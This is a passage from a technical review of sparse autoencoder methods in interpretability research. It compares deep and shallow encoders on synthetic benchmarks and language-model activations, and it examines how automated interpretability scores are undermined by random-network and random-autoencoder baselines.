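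### How to score a match

The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For every latent i and every feature j, researchers compute the correlation cᵢⱼ between the latent's activity and the feature's strength over many examples. A matching algorithm then pairs latents with features, one to one, so that the correlations within pairs have the largest possible total size. With P pairs,

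MCC = (sum of |cᵢⱼ| over the pairs) / P

An MCC of 1 means that every paired latent reproduces its feature exactly, up to scale and sign.

The combination code from the previous section, with latents for "first only", "second only" and "both", reconstructs every activation perfectly. But each latent's correlation with each feature has an absolute value of 0.58, so the MCC is 0.58. A latent for "exactly one of the two" is uncorrelated with either feature.

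Some papers apply the same pairing to directions and average the cosine similarity between learned and true dictionary vectors. In this example, the score is perfect because the "first only" latent writes g₁ and the "second only" latent writes g₂. A score for directions can therefore miss when a latent writes a true direction on the wrong examples, an error that flexible encoders can easily make.

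### What an MLP encoder adds

O'Neill and colleagues compared an MLP encoder with a shallow one on small synthetic data, with 16 features in 8 dimensions. Each example contains exactly three features, whose strengths come from a standard normal distribution. If the directions are in general position, each activation has only one code with three active features, so the task is solvable in principle. The encoders received different amounts of help:

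| Given in training | Still to learn | MLP encoder compared with shallow SAE |
|---|---|---|
| True codes | Encoder | MCC of the codes about 0.1 higher, with 1,024 hidden units |
| True dictionary | Encoder | MCC of the codes nearly 10% higher |
| Neither | Encoder and dictionary | Codes only slightly better; dictionary about 10% better |

Training an encoder on the true codes is ordinary supervised learning. The MLP's lead there shows that the activations contain information that one linear map and a threshold fail to extract, as the amortisation gap theorem predicts. But this is weak evidence about what an encoder would find without the true codes, because training on them gives it no opportunity to invent features. In a larger run with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the gap was slightly wider, but O'Neill and colleagues only tested encoders trained on the true codes,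 so the same limitation applies.

Training without the true codes or dictionary most resembles work on a real network. In this setting, the MLP's advantage was mostly in recovering the dictionary. Sparse coding, which searches for the best code for each example throughout training, beat the other methods by more than 10% at recovering the codes. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the numbers of features, dimensions and active features, the MLP and the shallow SAE recovered the codes about equally well in most cases, with the MLP slightly better when there were more dimensions. Sparse coding did better than both in almost every case. A deeper encoder therefore helps modestly in some settings, but less than a full search does.

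The differences between encoders are more informative than the absolute scores because half the strengths are negative. A ReLU latent that tracked a feature's positive strengths perfectly and stayed at zero for the negative ones would correlate with the signed strength at only about 0.73.

Real features also differ greatly in how common they are. O'Neill and colleagues imitated this with a Zipf distribution, which makes the second most common feature half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on, and they gave the common features larger strengths. With known codes, the MLPs reached an MCC of about 0.8, up from 0.6, and with a known dictionary the best scores rose from about 0.75 to 0.85. When neither was given, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Scores may have fallen because MCC counts every feature equally, while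 the rare ones provide few examples from which to learn a direction.

### Familiar features in unfamiliar combinations

In those data, any three features could occur together in both training and testing. Barin-Pacela and colleagues held some combinations out of training. The first feature occurs only with features from the first half of the list in their training data, and only with features from the second half in the held-out data. Every feature still appears in training, and every activation is still a sum of a few directions, but an encoder that recognises the first feature partly by the features that occurred with it in training will make mistakes. Besides computing the MCC, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each method's codes to tell whether the first feature's strength was above one half.

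One study compared several kinds of SAE with FISTA, the accelerated version of the ISTA search. An "oracle" ran FISTA with the true dictionary, while DL-FISTA learned the dictionary by alternating between searching for codes and updating the directions. With 50 to 10,000 features, a classifier on the oracle's codes was about 97% accurate on held-out combinations, so the activations contain enough information for this task.

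The paper reports the oracle's MCC as at least 0.95 in the results but at least 0.83 in the conclusion. It does not explain the difference, which may arise because the higher value accompanies a plot for familiar combinations and the lower one a statement about held-out combinations. The conclusion's description of 0.83 as "near-perfect" is too strong, but that value is still about twice what most of the SAEs reached.

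More data did not help the SAEs much. With 100 features, 47 dimensions and 10 active features, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and top-k SAEs levelled off at 0.35–0.45, even with up to 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested a deeper encoder, though only on a toy case with three features in a plane. The training data contained the first and second features together, and the second and third, but never the first and third. With an extra hidden layer of 256 units, the encoder recovered the codes of the training pairs almost perfectly. When tested on the first and third features together, it assigned every point to one of the training pairs. The extra capacity improved its fit to the training combinations, but it did not learn the rule that activations are sums. This is a severe test, because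 the new pair fills a region of the plane where the encoder had no training examples. The failure may be milder in a large body of text, where most features occur with many different features.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

An SAE can fail because its directions are wrong or because its encoder activates the wrong latents. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with FISTA, starting either from an empty code or from the SAE's own code. All versions scored about the same, with an MCC of 0.15–0.4. DL-FISTA reached 0.75–0.95 where it learned a good dictionary. They conclude that the dictionary limits recovery and that better inference cannot compensate for wrong directions.

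Some of the paper's own results weaken this conclusion. The first comparison used one fixed sparsity penalty for FISTA. With a better-chosen penalty, the swap raised the MCC for some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4 at 5,000 features, a considerable gain but still far below the oracle's 0.95. An appendix describes the swaps as a consistent improvement.

Top-k SAEs at 100 features do not fit the conclusion. Their dictionary vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, but only about half the latents the encoder activated were correct. A search with this dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on held-out combinations, while the top-k SAE's own codes scored 0.35–0.45 in the experiment with more data. These scores come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the encoder was weaker than the dictionary.

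At 5,000 features, the dictionary was clearly the problem. The cosine similarities were only 0.2–0.35, and about 3% of the latents the top-k SAE activated were correct. DL-FISTA did no better, with a similarity of about 0.25. However, these runs trained on 5,000 examples with 10 active features each, so each feature appeared about ten times. SAEs for language models train on many millions of activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only at 100 features, so we can't tell from their results whether dictionary learning fails at scale or just had too few examples.

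### The test on language models

On real activations, the true dictionary is unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only measure how useful the codes were. They trained classifiers for eight text-classification tasks on the codes and on the raw activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracies over three random seeds, in per cent, were:

| Model | DL-FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
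|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (± standard deviation) | 92.38 ± 0.07 | 92.21 ± 0.02 | 92.21 ± 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B (± standard error) | 95.79 ± 0.06 | 94.63 ± 0.05 | 95.62 ± 0.04 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the top-k SAE by 1.2 points, which is many times the error. It was ahead on all eight tasks, although its 0.31-point lead on news classification was within the error. Its lead over raw activations is much less certain. That lead is 0.17 points on both models, which is about the size of the spread between seeds on Pythia and a little over twice the combined standard error on Gemma. DL-FISTA beat the raw activations on six of the eight Gemma tasks, but each time by less than twice that task's combined error.

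The Pythia methods were trained on only 50,000 tokens of text, which is very little for an SAE, and none of the tasks held out combinations of features. The results show that a full search is practical with 16,384 latents and loses less information than a top-k SAE, but a classifier can do well on codes whose individual latents match no feature.

### Why the two studies are compatible

O'Neill and colleagues found that a dictionary improves when it is trained together with an MLP encoder, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that better inference on a finished dictionary helps little. These findings are compatible because the decoder fits its directions to the encoder's codes during training.

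Suppose that two on-off features have directions g₁ and g₂ at right angles, and that each is present in half the examples, independently of the other. The encoder always detects the first but misses the second whenever the first is present. Whenever latent 1 is active, the activation is then g₁ half the time and g₁ + g₂ the other half. The decoder does best by writing the average, so training gives

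d₁ = g₁ + ½g₂ and d₂ = g₂

The encoder's misses have mixed some of g₂ into the first direction, d₁. Suppose we freeze this dictionary and search for the best non-negative code, ignoring the sparsity penalty. For an example with both features, the search finds (1, ½), so it detects the second feature at half strength. For the first feature alone, it finds (0.8, 0) and leaves an error, because no non-negative code can remove the g₂ in d₁. Refitting the dictionary to these codes reduces the amount of g₂ in d₁, relative to g₁, from a half to a quarter. Better inference therefore helps most when the dictionary can still be updated.

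Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that when DL-FISTA started from a top-k SAE's dictionary instead of a random one, its MCC on held-out combinations rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five updates, while a random start needed about fifty. A deeper encoder might therefore be worth using in training even if it is unreliable on new combinations, since a researcher could keep its dictionary and run a search afterwards. Neither study tried this with an MLP encoder.

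### A larger benchmark with a known hierarchy

Synthetic data is a poor match for a language model's activations if its features are independent and all behave alike. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child can be present only if its parent is, and siblings can't be present together. They also add correlations between features and make some features much more common than others. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, reasoning that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

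How much a deeper encoder can contribute depends on how badly features interfere. If directions are random and strengths similar, the other features present disturb a linear reading of one feature by roughly √((k − 1)/n) of its strength, with k features present in n dimensions. By this estimate, the synthetic data differ considerably:

| Data | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Typical interference |
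|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, small | 16 | 8 | 3 | 0.50 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, large | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.31 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, at 100 features | 100 | 47 | 10 | 0.44 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 on average | 0.21 |

On SynthSAEBench, linear classifiers trained with the true labels detect the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.97, while the best SAE reaches about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that are detected. Each classifier has the same form as one unit of a shallow encoder, a linear function followed by a threshold. The shallow SAEs therefore fall short because training without labels does not find the right weights, even though they exist. On data like these, extra encoder layers can add little to detection, though they could still improve the dictionary during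 training.

The benchmark also included a matching-pursuit SAE, which has a stronger encoder that greedily picks and subtracts one direction at a time. It reconstructed the activations better than any other SAE in the comparison but scored poorly on both MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to work on their own, scored best on both measures but reconstructed the activations rather badly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, packing the same features more tightly. As the packing became tighter, other SAEs explained less of the variance, while the matching-pursuit SAE explained more but matched the true features less well.

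Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between directions, and that this may be why simple encoders are so hard to beat. The inference is reasonable for a greedy search. With 25 picks from 4,096 directions, it can approximate almost any vector more closely in 256 dimensions than in 1,536, whether or not it picks the true features. But matching pursuit sets each contribution in turn and never corrects earlier ones. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, if two directions overlap by ρ and the features have strengths α₁ and α₂, the first pick is assigned a strength of α₁ + ρα₂ instead of α₁. An encoder that revises its whole code in each round avoids this error, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested neither that kind nor an MLP. Their result does establish that a stronger encoder's lower reconstruction error is not evidence of better features, even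 when the decoder is linear.

### Concepts with other shapes

In the tests so far, every feature has been a direction. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examine what each encoder can detect when concepts have other shapes. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. A top-k latent is active where its pre-activation is among the k largest, which suits concepts that lie at different angles. Fixing k also builds in the assumption that every concept needs the same number of latents.

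Hindupur and colleagues tested the first assumption on clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. A straight line could separate the outer clusters, which lay far from the origin, from the rest, but it could not separate the inner ones. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. Top-k latents also struggled with the inner cluster. To test the assumption about k, they made five clusters in 128 dimensions that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A top-k SAE explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions along which that cluster varied. The other encoders could use more latents for clusters that varied along more dimensions.

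Their alternative encoder, SpaDE, measures the distance from the activation to each of a set of learned points and activates the latents of the nearest ones. The number of active latents varies by input. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and on four of ten image classes in DINOv2, a vision model.

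This is the best synthetic evidence that a simple encoder can miss real structure, and a deeper encoder could form the same curved boundaries. But each data point belongs to only one cluster, so the experiments test how well an encoder separates groups, not whether it can disentangle features that are present together. SpaDE also split one of the clusters into two. The transformer's labels came from the grammar, and the vision model's came from the image set. A perfect score on these labels shows that the activations separate the classes, but not that the network treats each class as a unit.

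Curved concepts also make recovery harder to define. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a dictionary can capture such a shape with a few directions that span it or with many points placed along it. In both cases, several latents together represent one concept, so a score that pairs each feature with a single latent is unsuitable.

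### What a linear generator leaves open

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. That reasoning holds for SAEs that also assume linear features, but an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder might fail on sums of directions and still suit a network that represents some concepts in another way. A linear decoder is the correct answer for the data from all these generators except the clusters, so those data cannot show any advantage of a non-linear one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave curved features to future work. They also say that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how tightly the model packs them, so the settings of any generator are partly guesses.

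Synthetic activations also have no later layers that use them. In such data, a latent for "exactly one of the two" is always an error because the generator has no such feature. In a language model, the same latent would be correct if an earlier layer had computed that distinction and a later one used it.

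## Interpretability scores on language models, and on random networks

The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can still check whether SAE latents have clear descriptions. In two experiments on GPT-2 Small, deeper SAEs did as well as shallow ones or better on this test. These results are hard to interpret, because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also score well.

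### How automated scoring works

An SAE has too many latents for people to read through, so language models do both the describing and the checking. An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written explanation of it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

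1. They picked 200 latents at random from each SAE, leaving out those with an activation frequency below one in a million.
2. For each latent, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description of what the latent responds to.
3. They put together a test set of 100 passages, 50 that activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
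4. A separate GPT-4o-mini model read the description and predicted, for each test passage, whether the latent was active. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gets about 0.5.

This test is called detection. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the scoring model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. A description that names the right topic but the wrong words can score well on detection and badly on fuzzing. Simulation, an older method that takes more compute, has the model predict how strongly the latent activates, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

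The choice of non-activating examples affects all of these scores. Suppose a latent is active on the word "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its explanation is "the word 'bank'". This explanation gets a nearly perfect score against random passages, because they rarely contain the word. It would do no better than guessing if all the non-activating passages were about money and contained "bank". A commenter under *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, the post in which Abraham tested deep SAEs, suspected that many latents that respond to a word only in a certain context get explanations that mention only the word. The commenter's group was adding an option to choose non-activating examples that resemble the activating ones.

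A test set in which half the passages activate the latent also makes descriptions look more precise than they are. Suppose a latent is active in 1% of passages and the scoring model is right 90% of the time on both activating and non-activating passages. The latent gets a score of 0.9. But in 1,000 ordinary passages, the scoring model using the same description would correctly pick out 9 of the 10 that activate the latent and wrongly pick out 99 others. The commenter also wanted to report accuracy at each latent's real firing rate, which would reveal the problem.

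The scoring model only compares a description with a latent's activity on text, and the network under study matters only as the source of the activations. A latent can therefore score well whether it regroups the network's features, separates them better or follows a distinction that the network never makes, as long as a language model can describe the pattern. The latent for "French or a contract, but not both" could even score well with the wrong description. If French contracts are rare, a random set of passages contains hardly any, so "French texts or contracts" predicts the latent almost perfectly.

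### Non-sparse layers on both sides

Abraham trained three top-k SAEs on the activations after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using 7.5 billion tokens. Each had 24,576 latents, with 128 active at a time. One SAE was shallow, and the others had one or two non-sparse layers on each side of the sparse layer, with the decoder's widths mirroring the encoder's:

| Non-sparse layers on each side | Widths from activation to sparse layer | Weights in encoder and decoder |
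|---|---|---|
| 0 | 768 → 24,576 | 38 million |
| 1 | 768 → 1,536 → 24,576 | 78 million |
| 2 | 768 → 1,536 → 3,072 → 24,576 | 163 million |

Abraham scored the latents with an open-source pipeline from EleutherAI, a research group. Both deep SAEs scored slightly higher than the shallow one on detection and no lower on fuzzing. In a separate comparison with fewer latents, an SAE with one non-sparse layer on each side reconstructed activations better than a shallow one at the same sparsity. Abraham found this unsurprising, since the deep SAE is more expressive, and noted that reconstruction does not measure interpretability.

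The comparison does not control for the number of weights, which the table calculates from the layer widths. The deepest SAE has more than four times as many weights as the shallow one. A shallow SAE would need about 51,000 latents to match the first deep SAE's weight count and about 106,000 to match the second's. Latents in wider SAEs tend to be more specific, which might make them easier to describe, so a wider shallow SAE might have matched the deep SAEs' scores. Abraham suggested the reverse control, a deep SAE with fewer latents. With one non-sparse layer on each side, it could have about 11,500 latents and the same 38 million weights as the shallow SAE.

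The SAEs also differed in their share of dead latents, which tended to rise with depth. Abraham counted a latent as dead after 1.5 million inputs without activity. He called this his biggest technical challenge, and because of it he did not claim that either architecture was more interpretable. A commenter pointed out that the scoring pipeline silently leaves out dead latents, so the average score covers only live latents, which make up a different share of each SAE.

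Abraham knew about the exclusion but was more concerned about how dead latents affect those that remain. With k fixed at 128, the average latent is active on 0.52% of tokens if all 24,576 are alive, but on 1.04% if half are dead. Latents that are active more often may cover more material and be harder to describe. He therefore thought it plausible that deep SAEs would be more interpretable than shallow ones after controlling for dead latents. The bias could also go the other way if most of the latents that die would have been hard to describe.

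The same commenter informally tested stacked top-k layers on the small model TinyStories-8M. The number of dead latents also grew with the number of layers, but a lower learning rate reduced them to around 3% without hurting performance. The commenter gave no interpretability scores, so the test shows only that the dead-latent problem may be fixable. Abraham replied that he had almost eliminated dead latents in his own SAEs with a small penalty on how much the latents' average inputs differ from one another, but he gave no new interpretability scores for those SAEs.

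### Do interpretable deep latents count against superposition?

Abraham took his scores to support the idea that superposition, in which networks store features as overlapping directions, does not fully explain the success of SAEs. If it did, he argued, a single linear map should be enough to separate the features, and further non-linear layers should mix them up again. Interpretable deep latents would then be unlikely, but he found them. He suggested instead that people may simply find sparse descriptions easier to understand, whatever the network does.

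The argument assumes that extra layers should jumble the features, but there is good reason to doubt this. A hidden layer can pass an activation on unchanged by using two units for each number xᵢ, ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ), whose difference is xᵢ. For GPT-2 Small, this takes 2 × 768 = 1,536 units, which is the width of the hidden layer next to the activation in both deep SAEs. The same construction works in the decoder. The deep SAEs could therefore do everything the shallow one did, and if the shallow SAE's latents correspond to superposed features, it is not obvious why training would replace them with something less orderly.

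Extra layers could also produce interpretable latents by separating superposed features better, in which case superposition would predict that depth helps. The deep SAEs reconstructed activations better, so they did more than copy the shallow solution, but we can't tell from the scores what the additional computation was.

Abraham also suggested a rival account, in which the extra layers group co-occurring features and then ungroup them. Superposition would then still be the full explanation. He proposed looking for similarities between the encoder and decoder that would point to such grouping, but left this for future work. Another test would be to train a shallow SAE on the same activations and check whether each deep latent is active when a recognisable set of shallow latents is active together. Abraham wrote that, in hindsight, his results did not strongly confirm his original intuition.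 That seems right, because interpretable deep latents are about equally likely whether or not superposition is the full explanation.

### An MLP encoder with a linear decoder

O'Neill and colleagues found a much larger gain from depth. They trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens and a dictionary of 16,896 directions for each. The first was a shallow ReLU SAE, and the second had an MLP encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third was a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which searches for a sparse code in 100 steps for each batch of activations. All three decoders were linear.

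| Method | Median F1 | Average L0 | Normalised error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow SAE | about 0.6 | 35.7 | 0.061 | 11% |
| MLP encoder | 0.83 | 31.1 | 0.055 | 22% |
| LCA | about 0.6 | about 18.6, after dropping tiny values | 0.070 | none |

The MLP encoder did better than the shallow SAE on every measure except dead latents. It reconstructed activations slightly more accurately with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to describe.

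To get the F1 scores, O'Neill and colleagues sampled 500 latents from each method. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o the ten tokens that activated it most strongly, in context. They also gave it the words that the latent's dictionary direction makes more or less likely as the model's next token, which they could identify because the decoder is linear. A second GPT-4o instance then judged at least five new activating examples and five non-activating ones, with the relevant tokens marked, as in fuzzing.

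The shallow SAE's median F1 of about 0.6 is surprisingly low. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, a scoring model that always answers "active" gets 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The shallow latents could still be meaningful, since a model that finds two out of five activating examples with no false positives gets only 0.57. But the shallow SAE is a weak baseline, and a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap. O'Neill and colleagues named top-k and JumpReLU SAEs as the next ones to test.

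The SAE with the MLP encoder was also about six times as large, with 162 million weights to the shallow SAE's 26 million, counted as before. The dead latents are less of a problem here than they might seem, because the average live latent was active on about 0.24% of tokens in both SAEs (L0 divided by the number of live latents). A difference in average firing rate therefore cannot explain the higher scores, although the two SAEs could still have different mixes of common and rare latents.

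O'Neill and colleagues compared the three sets of scores with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the observations together and tests whether the average rank differs between groups. They report H = 1856.33, but with one score for each of the 1,500 latents, H could be at most 1,499, the number of observations minus one. The test must have used at least 1,858 observations, perhaps individual predictions or several scores per latent, but they don't specify which in their description of the test. If several observations came from the same latent, they were not independent, and the reported p-value below 0.001 overstates the certainty. Even so, with 500 latents per method, a gap between medians of 0.6 and 0.83 is unlikely to be due to chance, and the more serious uncertainty is about what caused it.

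Given the theorem about the amortisation gap, the obvious explanation for the MLP encoder's lead over the shallow SAE would be more accurate inference. But then the LCA should also have done well on GPT-2, as sparse coding had on synthetic data, and it scored no better than the shallow SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attributed this to poor training of the LCA, which is consistent with its higher reconstruction error. They also wrote that the MLP encoder's lead still needed investigation.

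The MLP's latents may also have been simpler. O'Neill and colleagues' examples include an MLP latent for "to" before an infinitive and another for "than" in comparisons, whereas one of the shallow SAE's latents is active on "first" in the phrase "first come, first served basis". When the non-activating examples are random, a latent that is active on a single common word is about the easiest kind to score. The paper lists only three examples for each SAE, far too few to establish a pattern, but measuring how many different words activate each latent would show whether the MLP's are simpler.

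O'Neill and colleagues state in the abstract of the version published in 2025 that more expressive encoders "achieve greater interpretability" on language models. They present the scores as an answer to the concern that powerful encoders learn unnatural features that nobody can interpret, and the scores do count against that concern. But Bricken and colleagues worried about features that the model itself cannot access, and such features could still be easy to describe.

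### Good scores on random transformers

If a high score showed that an SAE had found what a network learned, SAEs trained on a network that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained shallow top-k SAEs with 32 active latents on five versions of each model:

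| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
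| Control | Fresh random noise at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

An embedding is the vector a model assigns to a token before the first layer. In the control, each occurrence of a word gets a new random vector, so nothing in the activations consistently corresponds to any word.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score explanations, mainly by fuzzing. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scoring model ranks a randomly chosen activating example above a randomly chosen non-activating one. Guessing would score 0.5. On the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random networks overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave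 similar results.

The random networks scored relatively low at the smallest model sizes, and the gap between them and the trained networks narrowed as the models grew. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues' interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also discuss an earlier chess experiment, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that many concepts in language are rare, so text already has a sparse structure that matches its meaning before any network processes it, while the useful concepts in a board game need not be rare.

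A random network can preserve sparse structure in its input. If a vector x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Gz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WG)z, which has the same sparse code z but different directions. A transformer also has non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a random two-layer MLP did not destroy the sparse structure. It also made its inputs easier to encode sparsely, including pure Gaussian noise. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve the structure of text or add some of their own.

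The autoencoder does not necessarily invent the latents it finds in a random network. A random transformer still gives each token its own fixed embedding, unless the experimenter prevents this, and later layers add to that vector. The activation on "than" therefore contains something that distinguishes it from the activation on "to", and a latent for "than" correctly describes something the network represents but did not learn. The experiment shows that a shallow SAE can get a high average score even when the network has learned no computation.

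Heap and colleagues expected the latents of trained networks to be more abstract than those of random networks. To test this, they calculated the share of each latent's total activity that fell on each token, then took the entropy of that distribution. Entropy is zero if a latent is active on only one token, and it rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. Average entropy rose from earlier to later layers in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise with the layer, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

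Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, because the control's latents had high entropy throughout even though their descriptions were hardly better than guesses. A latent for an abstract property should have both high entropy and a high score, so the two measures are more useful together. Calculating both for the MLP encoder on GPT-2 would show whether its lead comes from single-word latents.

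The first version of the paper, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title emphasizes the metrics. In their conclusion, Heap and colleagues describe the usual metrics as "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

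### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. They trained shallow SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 500 million tokens and up to 131,072 latents, and compared them with three restricted versions. The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active latents and a variant of the top-k SAE that fixes k only on average over a batch:

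| Version | What stays random | Variance explained | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Every dictionary vector stays close to its random starting point | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | All dictionary vectors | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | All encoder directions; thresholds and decoder still learn | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

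Single-latent probing measures how well the best single latent predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, where guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, the researchers replace some of one word's latents with another word's. For example, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris.

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability (0.87 in the abstract), and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They say that, as a minimal sanity check, any new SAE design should clearly outperform the restricted versions.

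However, the soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because training can move its vectors as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A vector of length one can meet this limit by combining 0.8 times its starting direction with 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, so the trained vector can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, compared with the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions.

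Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a vector has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature's direction. This does not settle whether the vector can write a useful amount of that direction. They also tried a tighter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31. The causal editing score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Both scores held up well, but this test did not use random directions.

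The stricter baselines did worse. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across the layers, models and SAE types that Korznikov and colleagues tested with three random seeds. They say that about a quarter of these comparisons were not significant, but their own counts give 19 of 60, or nearly a third. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines as a group match the fully trained SAE, though they come uncomfortably close for a procedure that leaves half the autoencoder random. The interpretability scores come from a single run, so they have no error bars.

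Automated scoring depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Even with a frozen encoder, where each latent is active when the activation lies far enough along a random direction, some latents had clear descriptions, such as words expressing kindness. With a soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can learn freely, and the latents scored almost as well as those of an ordinary SAE even though their decoder directions were largely random. A trained encoder can therefore produce describable latents without a dictionary that closely matches the network's features. A deeper encoder has more freedom to do this, so its interpretability scores are weaker evidence about the dictionary.

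Reconstruction quality did not reveal such mismatches either. In a synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues made some features far more common than others. Four types of shallow SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. The small improvements in reconstruction that came with depth on GPT-2 are therefore little reason to trust the higher interpretability scores.

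### A random baseline for depth

None of these four studies trained a deep SAE on a random network. Abraham tested deeper SAEs only on a trained model, as did O'Neill et al., while Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. applied their random baselines only to shallow SAEs. The gain from depth may differ between random and trained networks. A random transformer's activation contains traces of earlier tokens as well as the current one, and a deeper encoder could combine them into patterns that a shallow encoder cannot detect.

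The most informative experiment would train both kinds of SAE on both kinds of network. If an MLP encoder raised the median F1 from 0.60 to 0.83 on the trained network and from 0.60 to 0.80 on a random one, most of the gain would not depend on what the network learned. If the score stayed at 0.60 on the random network, the gain would depend on learned structure. Probing researchers similarly use control tasks with random labels to measure how much a classifier can achieve on its own.

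Researchers could also test the effect of depth by freezing an MLP encoder's hidden layer at its random starting weights and training only the sparse layer and the decoder. If the interpretability scores stayed the same, the hidden layer would not need to learn anything to produce them. An SAE with many random hidden units would also have nearly as many weights as the fully trained one, which would help separate the effect of size from that of learning.

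Even a clear difference between trained and random networks would leave one kind of spurious latent undetected. An encoder can compute "French or a contract, but not both" only if the activation contains information about both properties, and training may make that information much easier to extract. The latent could then be absent from the random network and score well on the trained one, even though the trained network never computes this combination itself.

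## Whether stacked sparse layers find a hierarchy

Some researchers add sparse levels to an SAE because they want an organised dictionary, with general latents at the top and more specific ones below. In 2007, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng had already trained two stacked sparse layers, one after the other, on small patches of natural images. Units in the first layer responded to edges at particular positions and angles. The second layer learned which of those units tended to respond together, and its units picked out longer contours, corners and junctions. Anyone could check these features against the photographs, but researchers don't know in advance whether a language model's activations contain anything comparable.

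Edges and corners form a hierarchy of parts and wholes, since a corner consists of edges. Most recent SAEs are designed to find a hierarchy of general and specific categories instead, such as dogs and corgis.

### What would count as a hierarchy

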